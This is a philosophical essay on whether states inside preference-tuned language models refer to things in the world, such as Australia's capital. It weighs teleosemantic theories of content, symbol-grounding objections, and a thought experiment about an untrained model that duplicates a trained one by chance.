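Shea asks how a system came to perform its tasks stably. As Williams sets out the theory, three processes can determine which outcomes count as success: natural selection, contribution to the survival of an individual organism or system, and learning from feedback. A state's content depends on the relation to the world that the system exploits to reach those outcomes. This relation may be a correlation, or a structural correspondence in which relations among internal states mirror relations among things outside. In a tuned model, the raters' preferences supply the feedback. If the feedback stabilized accurate answers about capitals, and the state's relation to capitals explains their accuracy, the state is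 about the capital.

| Theory | What fixes a state's content | What fills the role in a preference-tuned model | Is the state about Australia's capital? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske | The information that learning recruited the state to carry | Fine-tuning is the learning period, and the state gains influence over the next word | Yes, if fine-tuning recruited it for that information. Probably not on the strict 1981 account |
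| Millikan | The condition that the receiver needs in order to succeed | Earlier layers are the sender and later layers the receiver | Yes, if the receiver's success consists in a true answer |
| Neander | The feature that the producing system has the function of responding to | Earlier layers respond to the prompt | No, on the most direct reading. Perhaps, with an extension to distant objects |
| Shea | The relation that explains how the system came to perform its task stably | Raters' preferences are the feedback that stabilizes answers | Yes, if the relation to real capitals explains the accuracy |

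### When a structural match counts

Structural correspondence deserves separate treatment because researchers keep finding it in language models. Williams discusses work by Abdou and colleagues (2021), who gave colour words to models trained only on text and compared the resulting activity with a standard map of perceived colour. Similar colours tended to produce similar activity, to a modest but statistically significant degree. A better-known example of structural correspondence is in the rat hippocampus, where cells that respond to neighbouring places tend to be active together. In several models of route-planning, the rat uses this inner map to find the shortest way to a goal.

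Williams argues that such a match proves little by itself, because matches are easy to find. If neurons differed slightly in colour, for example, someone could pair them with objects so that the order of their hues mirrored some order among the objects, even though nothing in the brain responds to a neuron's hue. A match in a language model might be a coincidence of this kind, or it might be a by-product of learning how people use words. People use words like "turquoise" and "navy" in patterns that mirror relations among the colours, so a model that exploited only those patterns would match the colours too.

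A correspondence can therefore ground content only if the system exploits it, which Williams says requires two conditions. "Causal sensitivity" requires later processing to respond to the relations that make up the internal structure. "Success relevance" requires the system's success to depend on how closely that structure matches the thing outside the system. Distances in a frog's neural activity might happen to mirror the distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but that match would not explain how the frog catches its food.

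There is some evidence of causal sensitivity. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) studied how language models answer questions such as "What is the capital of Poland?" They found that certain layers add a particular vector to the model's activity, which changes its output from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector while the model was processing other countries tended to turn "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu". Often the intervention only moved the right city up the ranking, and in 37% of cases it had no effect. Williams speculates that a model might compute the offset between "France" and "Paris" and apply it to "Poland", in which case it would be using a relation between vectors, as the condition requires.

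Success relevance depends on the model's task, which Williams identifies from its training history. Williams concludes, much as Coelho Mollo and Millière do, that pre-training gives a model the task of predicting text, whereas RLHF can give it the task of giving true answers.

The task does not determine which correspondence the model exploits. A tuned model might give true answers by relying on word statistics alone, and a pre-trained model might rely on real geography to predict text. For instance, to imitate a writer who is bad at geography, the pre-trained model might start from the true capital and then give a different answer.

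Williams proposes an experiment to find out. The city that texts mention most often alongside a country is not always its capital. Texts probably mention Sydney alongside Australia more often than Canberra, for example, and Lagos alongside Nigeria more often than Abuja. Researchers could alter the activity in a layer to match either the real capitals or the word statistics more closely, and compare the effects on the model's success. They would measure success by how probable the outputs are as text for a pre-trained model, and by how accurate they are for a tuned model.

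Chen and colleagues (2023) did something similar with two pre-trained models. They trained probes, small separate networks, to read a city's latitude and longitude from the model's activity. When they pushed the activity away from the values for the city's true location, the model got worse at naming the country the city was in. Pushing it towards the true values helped only a little. Williams objects that Chen and colleagues scored whether answers were true, although neither model had undergone RLHF and so success should have meant producing probable text. Williams also objects that they altered only the match with real geography and made no comparison with word statistics. The experiment is good evidence that the spatial structure affects the answers, but it does not establish that the model succeeds because this structure matches the Earth rather than writing about the Earth.

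### Tracking without truth

The philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin think that no amount of such evidence would establish content. They defend radical enactivism, the view that basic minds engage with the world without representing it. They accept that features of the environment reliably cause some internal states, that these states guide behaviour, and that selection kept them because they do, but they deny that this makes the states true or false. On their view, the frog's state helps it respond to flies but does not represent that a fly is there. By the same reasoning, the state behind "Canberra" could guide a tuned model to the right word without being true or false of Australia.

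Mann and Pain reply by separating two demands that Hutto and Myin make together. The first is that a theory of content explain how states can be true or false, and the second is that it explain how someone can represent the same thing in different ways. Suppose Fred doesn't know that Mark Twain is his beloved neighbour Sam Clemens. He is hardly affected when he reads that Twain has died, but he is upset when he then hears that Clemens has died. His two beliefs have the same truth condition but different effects. Mann and Pain follow Millikan and explain the difference by saying that Fred has two mental structures that both stand for the same man, which doesn't require a second kind of content. The claim about language models concerns only reference, so it doesn't need a second kind of content even if this explanation fails.

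Mann and Pain argue that the objection about truth assumes that content is correlation plus function. If a state merely has the function of correlating with flies, it is fair to ask why a fly's presence should make it true. Millikan's theory does not have that form. In her theory, a sender produces a signal for a receiver to use, so the signal is supposed to correspond to something and may fail to. Tree rings, by contrast, cannot fail to have the natural relation to the tree's age that makes them signs of it. The signal's truth or falsity then explains why the receiver succeeds or fails. Mann and Pain add that other critics, including Tyler Burge and Michael Rescorla, ask for something more without specifying what.

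The reply works well for Millikan but helps Coelho Mollo and Millière less. Mann and Pain allow that Dretske's and Neander's theories can reasonably be read as correlation plus function, but they refer readers to Neander's own defence of that approach instead of arguing for it. Coelho Mollo and Millière require an informational link and the function of carrying that information, which looks much more like the kind of theory that Mann and Pain don't defend. To use Mann and Pain's reply, Coelho Mollo and Millière would have to rely on Millikan's version.

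Mann and Pain also suspect that part of the dispute is verbal. Hutto and Myin agree that functions set a standard by which the frog's state can fail, but they call its directedness towards flies "Ur-intentionality" and reserve "content" for something richer. Coelho Mollo and Millière could adopt this vocabulary and still hold that a model's states are directed at the world. However, they would lose their explanation of hallucination, which requires the state behind a wrong answer to misrepresent something. Hutto and Myin also think that true content depends on social practices, and a language model is a product of such practices in a way that a frog is not. Their position therefore leaves open whether language models have content, and the question becomes whether a model takes part in the practice of making claims or only reproduces its results.

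Cojocariu draws on Hutto and Myin but makes a different objection. He accepts teleosemantics as a description of the frog but denies that it applies to language models. The world selects among frogs by the standard of their own survival, and they succeed by coping with their surroundings, whereas tuning selects among texts by a standard the raters supply, and the model succeeds by producing adequate language. Cojocariu concludes that the model borrows its connection to the world from the raters. In his view, teleosemantics always presupposed an organism already in contact with its environment, and nobody noticed because every example was such an organism.

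Mann and Pain's reply does not address this, but one of their examples weakens it. A car may have a sensor that turns on the headlights when daylight fades. Mann and Pain treat the sensor's signal as having the function of tracking light, which it can fail to do, although the driver is the one who needs to see the road. So a state can have a tracking function even when someone else's needs set the standard. Cojocariu himself grants that Shea's extension of teleosemantics to learning makes the application to language models plausible at first sight. His further condition fits the animal cases, but that does not make it necessary. Borrowing from raters also does not make the model's meaning extrinsic, since raters are a source of the meaning, not its readers.

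### How the theory can decide the verdict in advance

One way to avoid choosing a theory is to try them all. Goldstein and Levinstein go through informational, causal, structural and teleosemantic conditions on representation, argue that language models meet each of them, and conclude that the models represent the world. This approach helps less with reference, because the same state could meet Neander's condition by being about wording and Millikan's by being about a city. The theories would then agree that the state represents something but disagree about what. Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge a similar limit for structural theories. Several sets of things can share a structure, so structure alone doesn't determine which of them a state is about.

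Theories of content can disagree in ways that no experiment on the finished model could settle. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an untrained model whose random starting parameters happen to match those of a fully trained one, so that it responds to every prompt in the same way. On their view its states have no functions, because it has no history of learning, and so none of its answers is correct or incorrect except by a reader's standard. They add that even brief fine-tuning would begin to change this. If content were instead whatever a probe can read from a model's activity, the two models would have the same content from the start, because the probe would work equally well on both. Anyone who thinks content should depend only on how a system works now will therefore reject the argument from preference fine-tuning without examining any training data.

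Shea's theory, in the form Williams gives it, is the best choice for a reader who wants a test that a language model could pass or fail. It lets feedback set the standard of success, so it does not exclude a text-only model from the outset. Training the model for accuracy is not enough to pass, because the relation between the model's internal state and the actual capital has to explain the accurate answers better than the state's relation to what people write. The choice does favour Coelho Mollo and Millière in one respect, because it allows a system to represent the world without perceiving it or having anything at stake in it, which Cojocariu would reject from the start.

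## Checking for an informational link to the world

A state inside a language model cannot have the function of carrying information about Australia's capital unless it can carry that information. Coelho Mollo and Millière call the connection this requires a causal-informational relation. One thing carries information about another in this sense when causes have produced a correlation between them, as with smoke and fire. The causes matter because correlations can also arise by luck. If someone's coin tosses happened to match the rain in Canberra for a month, tomorrow's toss still wouldn't help predict tomorrow's rain.

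Coelho Mollo and Millière consider the informational link the easiest part of their case, because such links are common in nature. They concede that a text-only model's causal links to the world are all indirect.

### How the world leaves traces in text

People who had visited Canberra, studied a map or followed the news from its parliament wrote sentences about the city. If Australia had made Melbourne its permanent capital, they would have written different sentences, training on them would have produced different parameters, and the model would now give a different word a high probability after "The capital of Australia is". The state that produces the word therefore depends on the fact, though indirectly, through what many people saw, remembered and typed. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe the text as bearing the world's "imprint".

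Coelho Mollo and Millière use research on iconicity, the non-arbitrary resemblance between some linguistic forms and what they stand for, to argue against Bender and Koller's sharp separation of form from meaning. "Veni, vidi, vici" lists three events in the order they happened, and "here and there" puts the nearer place first. These patterns show that the arrangement of words can reflect the arrangement of things, but they do little to explain how "The capital of Australia is Canberra" carries information about the world. Nothing in the shape or order of those words resembles the fact. The sentence carries information about the capital because the person who wrote it knew the fact, or had read someone who did.

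### Enriched uranium

Most people have never been near enriched uranium, yet they can think and talk about it. They learned of it from teachers, books and newspapers, which passed on what a few specialists had learned by handling it. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that reference doesn't require direct contact with the thing referred to. They see a language model as another link in the chain through which people pass on information, and they liken its representations of uranium to those of a newspaper reader.

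In their terms, these are non-basic representations, which get their meaning from other representations. In the visual cortex, for example, cells that detect shapes rely on cells that detect edges. With a language model, though, the basic representations are in people's heads. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't think this is a problem, because on their view intrinsic meaning can depend on a source.

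The comparison with testimony works for one word at a time, but it is less clear that it works for a whole vocabulary. Someone who hears about uranium for the first time has already seen metal, lifted heavy things and felt heat, and can use that experience to understand the description. A text-only model learns about metal, weight and heat only from what people have written, just as it learns about uranium. In their Brains Blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that this complete dependence on human mediation is "a substantial difference from the biological case". They don't discuss there whether the difference weakens the link, but Harnad thinks it is decisive.

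### Harnad's thousand words

Harnad replied to the preprint on his blog in June 2023, in a post called *Vector Grounding?*. He had only skimmed the paper and commented mainly on its abstract. The post begins with a comment from an anonymous correspondent, who makes much the same point as the uranium example. The correspondent says that language models are grounded indirectly in other people's experience, just as a blind person's knowledge of colour comes from what sighted people say about it.

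Harnad agrees that most words get their grounding from other words. Someone who can recognize horses and stripes can learn what "zebra" means from a description. But he argues that this cannot be true of every word, because definitions alone are circular, as in his Chinese dictionary example. His group analysed dictionaries to find the smallest set of words from which a reader could learn all the others through definitions alone. Such a set must include at least one word from every circle of definitions, and the group found that around 1,000 words were enough.

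Harnad argues that those words need direct grounding. The word "apple" is directly grounded for a person who can recognize apples and do things with them. People need not all start from the same 1,000 words, and they probably ground more than the minimum. For the same reason, Harnad argues, a blind person can make sense of what sighted people say about colour through her own experience of other things, as Helen Keller did, though she could neither see nor hear. A language model has no directly grounded words for descriptions to build on. A model that was also an autonomous robot, able to learn to recognize and handle the things its basic words refer to, "would have a shot at it" if its abilities came close to the full human range.

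In *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, Harnad (2025) now writes that language models "cannot do indirect grounding at all" and are cheating by matching patterns across an enormous store of text that grounded people wrote. He also puts more weight on action, arguing that a system has to learn its categories by trial and error, with feedback that corrects it when it does the wrong thing with a given kind of object. Receiving images from a camera would therefore not be enough.

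The dictionary analysis supports a narrower conclusion than Harnad's. It shows that a learner who relies on definitions must get about 1,000 words from somewhere else, but not that the learner's own senses and limbs must supply them, which is the point in dispute. A language model also doesn't learn by looking up definitions. Its training text includes eyewitness reports, instructions and arguments about matters of fact, and the patterns in that text depend on how things are. Harnad would reply that these are still only words, and that for a system with nothing but words, all of language is as circular as a dictionary. That is a good reason to doubt that the system could work out what the words mean, but a weaker reason to doubt that they carry information.

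### Whether both sides mean the same thing by grounding

Coelho Mollo and Millière object that sensorimotor states themselves need grounding. This objection works against a theory about inner images, but Harnad's 2023 reply is about what a system can do with actual apples, so the objection has to take another form. Someone who picks out apples by their look will also pick out wax ones, so we still need to explain what makes her ability an ability to recognize apples rather than apple-shaped objects in general.

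Harnad's account of category learning suggests that she learns to tell the difference by biting into a wax apple. But this answer explains what her ability is about by combining a causal link to apples with a history of corrective feedback, which is very close to the two conditions Coelho Mollo and Millière propose. The two sides then disagree mainly about whether the feedback has to come from dealing with the objects, as Harnad holds, or can also come from a rater's verdict on a sentence about those objects.

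Harnad disagrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière partly because he is asking a different question. He says that he doesn't really know what "intrinsic meaning" means, and that the paper seems to be about something other than what he meant by symbol grounding. He asks whether a model's words mean anything *to the model*. Coelho Mollo and Millière set understanding aside and ask whether the words are about anything when nobody is interpreting them. A model's words could be about apples without meaning anything to the model. But they also disagree about reference itself, since Harnad claims that the causal and historical relation it requires just is the capacity to recognize and manipulate the referent. The uranium example doesn't refute him, because he never required that capacity for every word.

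None of this breaks the informational link. Harnad holds that a language model can teach a person new words even though its own words are ungrounded, because only the learner needs grounding. The model could hardly do this reliably unless its outputs carried information about the things it describes. Harnad objects that the model cannot use this information as information about apples, but that objection concerns the function of the model's states.

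His point about teaching also shows that the comparison with testimony establishes little by itself. A printed encyclopaedia passes on information about uranium from people who have handled it to people who haven't, but nobody thinks the book has internal states with the function of tracking uranium. A model's place in the chain of transmission gives its states an informational link to uranium, but the encyclopaedia has such a link too.

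### Causal ancestry and live contact

Cojocariu accepts that a causal chain runs from fires, through people who write about fire, to a model's parameters, but objects that "causal ancestry is not causal coupling". When a fly crosses a frog's field of view, it controls the frog's detector, and if someone removes the fly, the detector stops responding. No fire controls a language model's states in this way.

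Cojocariu illustrates the difference with settlers who take a language model to Mars. For them, "outside" soon comes to mean a lethal near-vacuum, and their talk of weather shifts from rain to dust storms. The model will keep generating suggestions to step outside for fresh air until developers train it on text the settlers have written. He compares the model to a map of Earth carried to Mars. But a map of Earth still represents Earth when it is on Mars, so the comparison counts against his view. The model's advice is dangerous there because it draws on information about Earth, and that information could not be wrong for the settlers unless it was about something.

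If reference required live contact, we also couldn't refer to Napoleon, since no one's thoughts about him vary with what he is doing now. But the Mars story does show a real limit. A model that receives only text has no link to the world more recent than its training data, apart from news a user types into the prompt. Williams's case has the same structure, since the Polish capital moves and the developers don't retrain the model.

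Cojocariu also argues that a photograph of a cat does not refer to the cat, even though it preserves the layout of the scene through an excellent causal chain. Many people would disagree, since they take a passport photograph to be of its holder. He then imagines an AI-generated image that looks exactly like the photograph although no such cat exists, and he says language models are like the generated image. But he has already granted that the structure in a model's states is non-accidental and comes from people who dealt with the world. That makes the states more like a copy of a photograph, which still has an informational link to the scene. If a photograph doesn't refer, the reason must be something other than a missing informational link.

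### Cameras and robot bodies

Coelho Mollo and Millière claim that multimodality (training on images or sound as well as text) and embodiment are neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. Their examples of actual systems mostly concern whether these features are sufficient. A model with a camera that fails to refer doesn't show that a model without one can succeed, so the claim that cameras and bodies are unnecessary rests on the argument about text.

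Coelho Mollo and Millière's main example of a system that receives images but may not refer is CLIP, an image-and-text model from 2021. It is trained on captioned photographs. One network turns each photograph into a vector, another does the same for each caption, and training moves the vectors of matching pairs closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart. CLIP easily passes the informational check because people took the photographs and wrote the captions. Coelho Mollo and Millière also allow that a photograph may give more direct access to properties such as shape than a description does. They doubt that CLIP refers, however, because its training rewards only correct matching and has no clear standard of success beyond that.

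This may be too strict by their own reasoning. A caption such as "a dog on a sofa" usually accompanies a photograph of a dog on a sofa, so a state that tracks dogs would help match captions to images. They allow that predicting text can sometimes favour states that track the world, and a defender of CLIP could say the same about matching captions. Still, the example shows that better information about the world need not bring a clearer standard of correctness.

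Flamingo, a model that accepts images and text, adds vision to a language model whose parameters stay fixed. The system learns in training to convert the output of a visual network into a form the language model can use. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, the system has only whatever reference it inherits from the language model. But the visual connection does change the informational link. When someone shows Flamingo a photograph taken a minute ago, some of its states vary with a present scene, which is closer to the live contact that Cojocariu asks for. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept this and still ask whether training gave those states the function of tracking the scene.

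The language model in the SayCan robot also lacks that kind of training, since failed grasps never change it. Harnad would exclude SayCan too, because he requires a robot to *learn* to recognize and handle things. Despite their disagreement about text, both sides agree that attaching a body is not enough.

Vision-language-action models are a harder test, because developers train one model to turn images and instructions into movements. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss RT-2 and OpenVLA, which start from models already trained on text and images. Their later post adds Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π series. According to the post, such models learn from combinations of images, language, recorded movements, task descriptions and readings of the robot's bodily position. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this training keeps some internal states because they help the robot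 act successfully. This would strengthen reference by giving those states a standard that depends on physical objects.

How far training a robot links its model to the world depends on the kind of training. A model that only learns to reproduce recorded movements succeeds by matching the demonstrator, whether or not its own grasp would have held. The world affects this training indirectly, through people's choice to record successful grasps, much as it affects a language model through a careful author who writes true sentences for the model to imitate. If the robot tries the grasp itself and the model is updated according to whether the cup leaves the table, the result can affect the model without a person in between. This second kind comes closest to what Harnad asks for, although he would still want a robot with something like the full range of human abilities.

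### The missing description of the link

The argument so far traces the link from the world to the training text, then relies on the unexplained claim that training carries it into the model. The physicist Joo Yull Rhee objects in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* that without an account of what happens to the vectors, the causal-informational relation is "philosophically suggestive but mechanistically underdescribed". Knowing that the text carries information about the world doesn't tell us which pattern of activity in the model is linked to Paris, or how that pattern affects the next word.

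Rhee proposes that the model inherits a *referential profile*. For a person, this is an organized set of descriptions, memories, inferences, feelings and habits of correction that together pick out one thing. A geography lesson calls up Paris as the capital of France, and a conversation about art calls up the Louvre. Two speakers may have different associations and still talk about the same city, because they can correct each other and tell it apart from Paris, Texas. A language model has no memories of Paris, but its training text contains traces of how people talk about it. Training turns the relations in that text into numerical ones if they recur often enough and in varied enough contexts.

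On this account, a model's profile of Paris is spread over many parameters, not stored in a single number or neuron, and it may share those parameters with other profiles. The surrounding words determine which profile becomes active. "The Louvre is located in" should activate the profile of Paris, France, while a sentence about a road trip from Dallas may require the profile of Paris, Texas. As indirect evidence, Rhee cites research that found features inside models for particular entities, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Rhee concludes only that models *may* have a derivative form of reference.

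The complaint is fair, though it doesn't refute the condition. People knew smoke carried information about fire long before they understood combustion. But anyone who wants to check a particular state has to find it first. The idea of a profile helps somewhat, because they can look for activity that stays the same across different ways of talking about one Paris and changes when the topic is the other Paris.

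But a profile cannot supply the link to the world by itself. Tolkien's novels and the writing of their fans give the fictional city of Minas Tirith a rich profile. A model can describe its walls, name its rulers, distinguish it from Minas Morgul and correct a user who confuses the two. This profile may be better organized internally than those of many small French towns. Unlike talk about those towns, though, talk about Minas Tirith traces back to a novelist rather than to a real place. Rhee accepts that something else has to provide the link to the world, such as a chain of uses that passes a name from speaker to speaker.

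### When any correlation will do

The check is worthless if any correlation is enough to pass it, since the model's internal state behind "Canberra" correlates with many things besides which city is the capital. The fact that the world shaped the corpus as a whole doesn't help to choose between these correlations, because the claim is about this particular state and this city. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves say that a good theory of content for neural networks must distinguish genuine content from mere correlation.

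Choosing the strongest correlation doesn't work either, because a state can correlate more strongly with a text than with the fact the text describes. In the quiz about which of two cities is the capital, a state has two settings, "first" and "second". If a text names the right city nine times in ten, the state matches the text nine times in ten, and the two kinds of error are independent, then the state matches the fact with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. It carries about 0.53 bits of information about the text but only 0.32 bits about the fact.

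A state that pools many texts can match the facts better than any one text does. If three writers are each right nine times in ten and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 97% of the time. The gain is smaller when writers share a mistake, as they often do and may with Sydney. But if the model's only route to the world is its corpus, none of its states can carry more information about the world than about the corpus as a whole. What a state is about therefore has to depend on which of these correlations explains why the state is there, not on which is strongest. If the strongest correlation decided it, language models would represent only text, and a frog would represent only the light that reaches its eye, since the light is its only route to the fly.

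## Checking that training gives internal states a function

If a state in a language model is there because it correlates with capitals, something in the model's past must have favoured the state for that correlation. Coelho Mollo and Millière use theories that require this to be selection, or learning that works like selection. They take it as widely accepted that training resembles learning, but think it less clear that training involves the relevant kind of selection.

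### Three ways of keeping what works

Natural selection works on a population. Frogs inherit slightly different visual systems, and the frogs that catch more flies leave more offspring. A frog today has its visual system because its ancestors' versions did better than other frogs' versions.

Reinforcement can select among the behaviours of a single animal, without any reproduction. Suppose a rat in a box presses a lever, sniffs a corner and scratches a wall. It gets food only when it presses the lever, so it comes to press more and to sniff and scratch less.

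Gradient descent works on one set of parameters, adjusting all of them at once in each step. It doesn't compare two networks with different parameters and discard the worse one.

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is a form of artificial selection. In their view, training tends to retain configurations of weights (the model's parameters) that reduce error, much as evolution tends to retain traits that improve fitness. The function of a configuration is then its role in minimizing the loss. They say the "crucial disanalogy" is that mutations are random, whereas training moves the weights towards lower loss. They don't think this matters, because there is a goal in both processes, and a difference between normal and abnormal pursuit of it.

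They are probably right about randomness. A breeder who edited a gene to get exactly the trait she wanted would still be keeping that trait for its effect. The lack of rivals is a more serious difference. Gradient descent doesn't retain configurations of weights. Each step replaces the previous configuration, and the final one is just the one in place when training stops. If training retains anything for its effects, it must be something smaller than the whole configuration.

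Preference fine-tuning compares rival responses. DPO raises the probability of one response in a pair relative to the other, and RLHF favours the higher-scoring responses among those the model generates. The claim about reference concerns the states that produce these responses, so its defenders need to show that something like competition also happens between states inside the network.

### Competition inside one network

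A toy version of DPO shows how this could happen. Suppose the training pairs ask which of two cities is a country's capital, and several signals inside the network each favour one city or the other. A signal counts as +1 when it favours the preferred answer and −1 when it favours the rejected one. The network multiplies each signal by a strength and adds the results to get m, the quantity inside σ in the DPO loss. All the strengths start at 0, because they represent only the influence that signals gain or lose during tuning. Each training step then changes a signal's strength in proportion to

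the average of σ(−m) × signal over all the pairs.

Suppose one signal tracks which city is the capital and is right in nine pairs out of ten. Another tracks which city is more famous and is right in four out of ten, because the developers included many pairs like Canberra and Sydney. At the start m is 0 and σ(−m) is 0.5. The first step therefore changes the capital signal's strength by 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.1), or +0.4 units, and the fame signal's by 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.6), or −0.1.

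A third signal tracks which city is further inland. It is right in seven pairs out of ten, and its errors are independent of the capital signal's. It would gain 0.2 units on the first step. But suppose the capital signal had already reached a strength of 2 while the others were still at 0. The average of σ(−m) would then be about 0.195, and the inland signal would gain only 0.078, because the capital signal already gets most pairs right and leaves less to correct. One state's success can therefore slow the strengthening of another, even though there is only one network.

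This matters for Justin Garson's theory of functions, which extends the selected-effects view. It says a trait can get its function from an effect that contributed to differential retention, meaning that some things of its kind lasted while others did not, even if none of them reproduced. For example, a developing brain keeps some connections between nerve cells and loses others. Differential retention alone isn't enough, because hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, but resisting the waves is not the function of their hardness. Garson therefore also requires a population whose members affect one another's chances of lasting. Rocks on a beach generally don't do this, but nerve endings that compete for the same muscle fibre do.

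The signals in the toy example also affect one another's chances, so a defender could treat a network's internal states as a population in Garson's sense. This stretches the concept of a population, because states in a real network overlap and share parameters, and nobody can say exactly how many there are. Training a real network also changes what each state responds to, whereas in the toy example only the strength of each signal's effect on the answer changes.

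Shea's theory does not require a population. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, an abstract for the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, cites both Garson and Shea for the view that a function can come from a historical process of stabilization, such as learning from feedback. RLHF fits this description well because the scores are for the model's own responses, just as the food followed the rat's own pressing. DPO fits less well because developers can use pairs of responses written by another model, in which case the tuned model learns from successes and failures that were not its own. The feedback still shapes its later answers, which is probably enough for Shea's theory.

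Only some kinds of learning give a state the right sort of function. Grindrod, in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), doubts that training on next-token prediction alone can give a model a function that involves the world. His doubt is about what the function is directed at, because a state could have a function in predicting text without having one that involves something in the world, such as Australia.

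Coelho Mollo and Millière also mention selection by developers. People make many choices when they design and build a model, so models arguably undergo selection at least as much as other artefacts do. A developer who trains five versions and releases the most accurate is selecting among real rivals. But the developer is choosing between whole models, and most of the states inside the chosen model may have had nothing to do with the choice. This kind of selection is therefore too coarse to show that a particular state has the function of tracking capitals.

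### What survives training, and why

Goldstein and Levinstein distinguish a model's weights, which last, from its activations, the temporary patterns that occur while it processes a prompt. They suggest that activations represent things, but their argument that training confers functions is about weights.

A burst of firing in the visual cortex ends almost at once, but evolution preserved an arrangement of cells that produces such bursts when an edge appears. Similarly, training preserves a network's disposition to produce a pattern of activity, and this disposition can survive even if every weight changes a little.

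The claim about function is then a claim about why training preserved the disposition. In their Brains Blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that such states persist because they carry information that matters to success in the task. This is true only if training would have weakened the patterns, or would not have strengthened them as it did, had they not correlated with capitals.

A state can also survive fine-tuning for other reasons. The preference pairs may have been irrelevant to it, so training left it unchanged. The KL penalty in RLHF may have preserved it regardless of how the state affects accuracy. Or the state may share parameters with a more useful one and have been strengthened as a side effect, much as evolution preserved the sound of the heartbeat along with the pumping. Survival is therefore weak evidence that a state has a function. An increase in the state's influence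 during training is better evidence, provided that accuracy explains the increase.

A state that was already strong can also gain a function if fine-tuning keeps it from weakening. For example, if updates on pairs about cooking happen to weaken the capital signal and the model starts getting capitals wrong, pairs about capitals will push the signal back up.

### A duplicate without a history

Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an untrained model whose random parameters happen to match those of a trained one. This case is a severe test for any theory that relies on history. Both models assign "Canberra" the same probability, and changing the same internal activity has the same effects in both. Yet on their account, only the trained model can refer to Canberra.

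The case resembles a well-known thought experiment in which a perfect duplicate of a person, called Swampman, forms by chance from matter in a swamp. Many people find it obvious that Swampman would have thoughts about trees and water. The blog post *Teleosemantics & Swampman* distinguishes *historical* optimization, in which some process shaped a thing for a purpose, from *structural* optimization, in which a thing is arranged so that assuming a purpose predicts its features well. The post explains that if structural optimization is enough for meaning, Swampman's thoughts have content, but "1+1=2" also means something when drifting gas particles spell it by accident. If meaning requires historical optimization, then neither the accidental equation nor Swampman's thoughts mean anything.

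A commenter on the post proposes an intermediate position, that a system's states can have content if some of its mechanisms produce signals and others use them, whatever the system's origin. Swampman has such mechanisms, but the gas does not. The accidental language model would also qualify, because its earlier layers produce states that its later layers use. The commenter concedes that without a history it may be unclear which use of a signal determines its content.

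That concession creates a problem for language models. In Williams's example, where Poland has moved its capital, whether "Warsaw" is wrong depends on whether the model's task is to name the capital or to predict what people write. In principle, training for either task could have produced the same parameters. The accidental model had neither kind of training, so anyone who thinks its words refer needs another way to decide what would count as a mistake.

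The post also reports the philosopher David Papineau's reply to the Swampman problem. He compares teleosemantics to the discovery that water is H2O. We can imagine another chemical that behaves just like water, but that doesn't refute the discovery, and a theory of what content actually is doesn't have to fit every imaginable creature either. A model that arises by chance is not a practical concern. If a model has 100 billion parameters and each is stored as 16 random bits, the chance of matching a given trained model is one in 2 to the power of 1.6 trillion. Ordinary copies aren't a problem either, because a copy has its parameters only because training produced them in the original, so it inherits the original's history. If that history was only pre-training, though, it may be the wrong sort.

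Papineau's reply protects the theory from refutation by a freak case, but it is still odd that, on a historical account, someone could know everything about how a model works now and not know whether its words refer. This applies to real models too, since no one can tell from a model's weights alone which preference pairs produced them.

*Teleosemantics & Swampman* suggests that Swampman's brain would soon start correcting his thoughts as he looked around, and that this history of correction would give his thoughts content even by the historical standard. An accidental language model would not acquire such a history by answering questions, however many it got right, because answering them leaves its parameters unchanged.

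Fine-tuning would begin to give the accidental model a training history, as Coelho Mollo and Millière say, and under the DPO formula this would start with the first pair. The frozen original would be the accidental model itself, so m would start at 0, and the first Canberra pair would strengthen whatever state favoured Canberra over Sydney. After one step, though, nearly all of that state's influence would still be due to luck. To give the state a function, training would have to continue until the state's information explained a substantial part of its influence, and no particular step marks that point. Pairs about capitals could also give functions to the states behind answers about capitals while leaving the states behind equally good answers about chemistry accidental.

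### Functions that come from design and use

Artefacts usually get their functions from people's intentions, without any need for selection. A corkscrew is for opening bottles because someone designed it for that. Parts of a language model are harder to explain this way, because engineers don't write them by hand and mostly don't know what a given state does. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* reports Hurshman's argument, in *Do opaque algorithms have functions?* (2024), that the components of opaque neural networks have no functions derived from intentions, because engineers lack the beliefs about those components that such functions would require. This conclusion doesn't affect the argument from training, since selection can favour a part without anyone knowing that it exists.

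The conference abstract instead defends a way for people's intentions to give functions to a system's components. It argues against etiological functions, which come from a thing's causal history, and proposes "deployment functions". An AI system has the deployment function of doing something if people design, deploy or use it to do that. A component has the deployment function of doing something if doing it contributes to the system's function. Suppose a company deploys a chatbot to answer factual questions, and one of its internal states contributes to this by carrying information about capitals. Carrying that information is then the state's function, whatever the chatbot was trained to do.

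The abstract's main example is ancient Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater. Certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans could not have conceived of these structures, but they wanted concrete that would last in the sea, and the minerals helped it do so. According to the abstract, forming the structures was therefore the minerals' function. Likewise, an engineer who wants accurate answers can indirectly give a function to an internal state of the model that she has never heard of.

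The example answers Hurshman, but it doesn't show that history is irrelevant. If Roman builders kept using a recipe because their harbours survived, the minerals also have a history of selection. A better test would be the first batch anyone mixed for use in the sea. Its minerals have a function immediately on the deployment account, whereas on a selected-effects account minerals have one only after a successful recipe is repeated.

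The abstract sets three requirements for an account of functions in AI systems. The account must be normative, so that a part can malfunction rather than merely play a different causal role. It must allow misrepresentation. It must also be relevant to the explanations people seek when they attribute representations to a model. According to the abstract, historical functions meet the first two requirements, but deployment functions do better on the third. Researchers who study a model's internal workings usually want to predict its failures, reduce bad behaviour or build something more useful, so they care about the tasks people use the model for now, which may differ from the tasks that shaped it in training.

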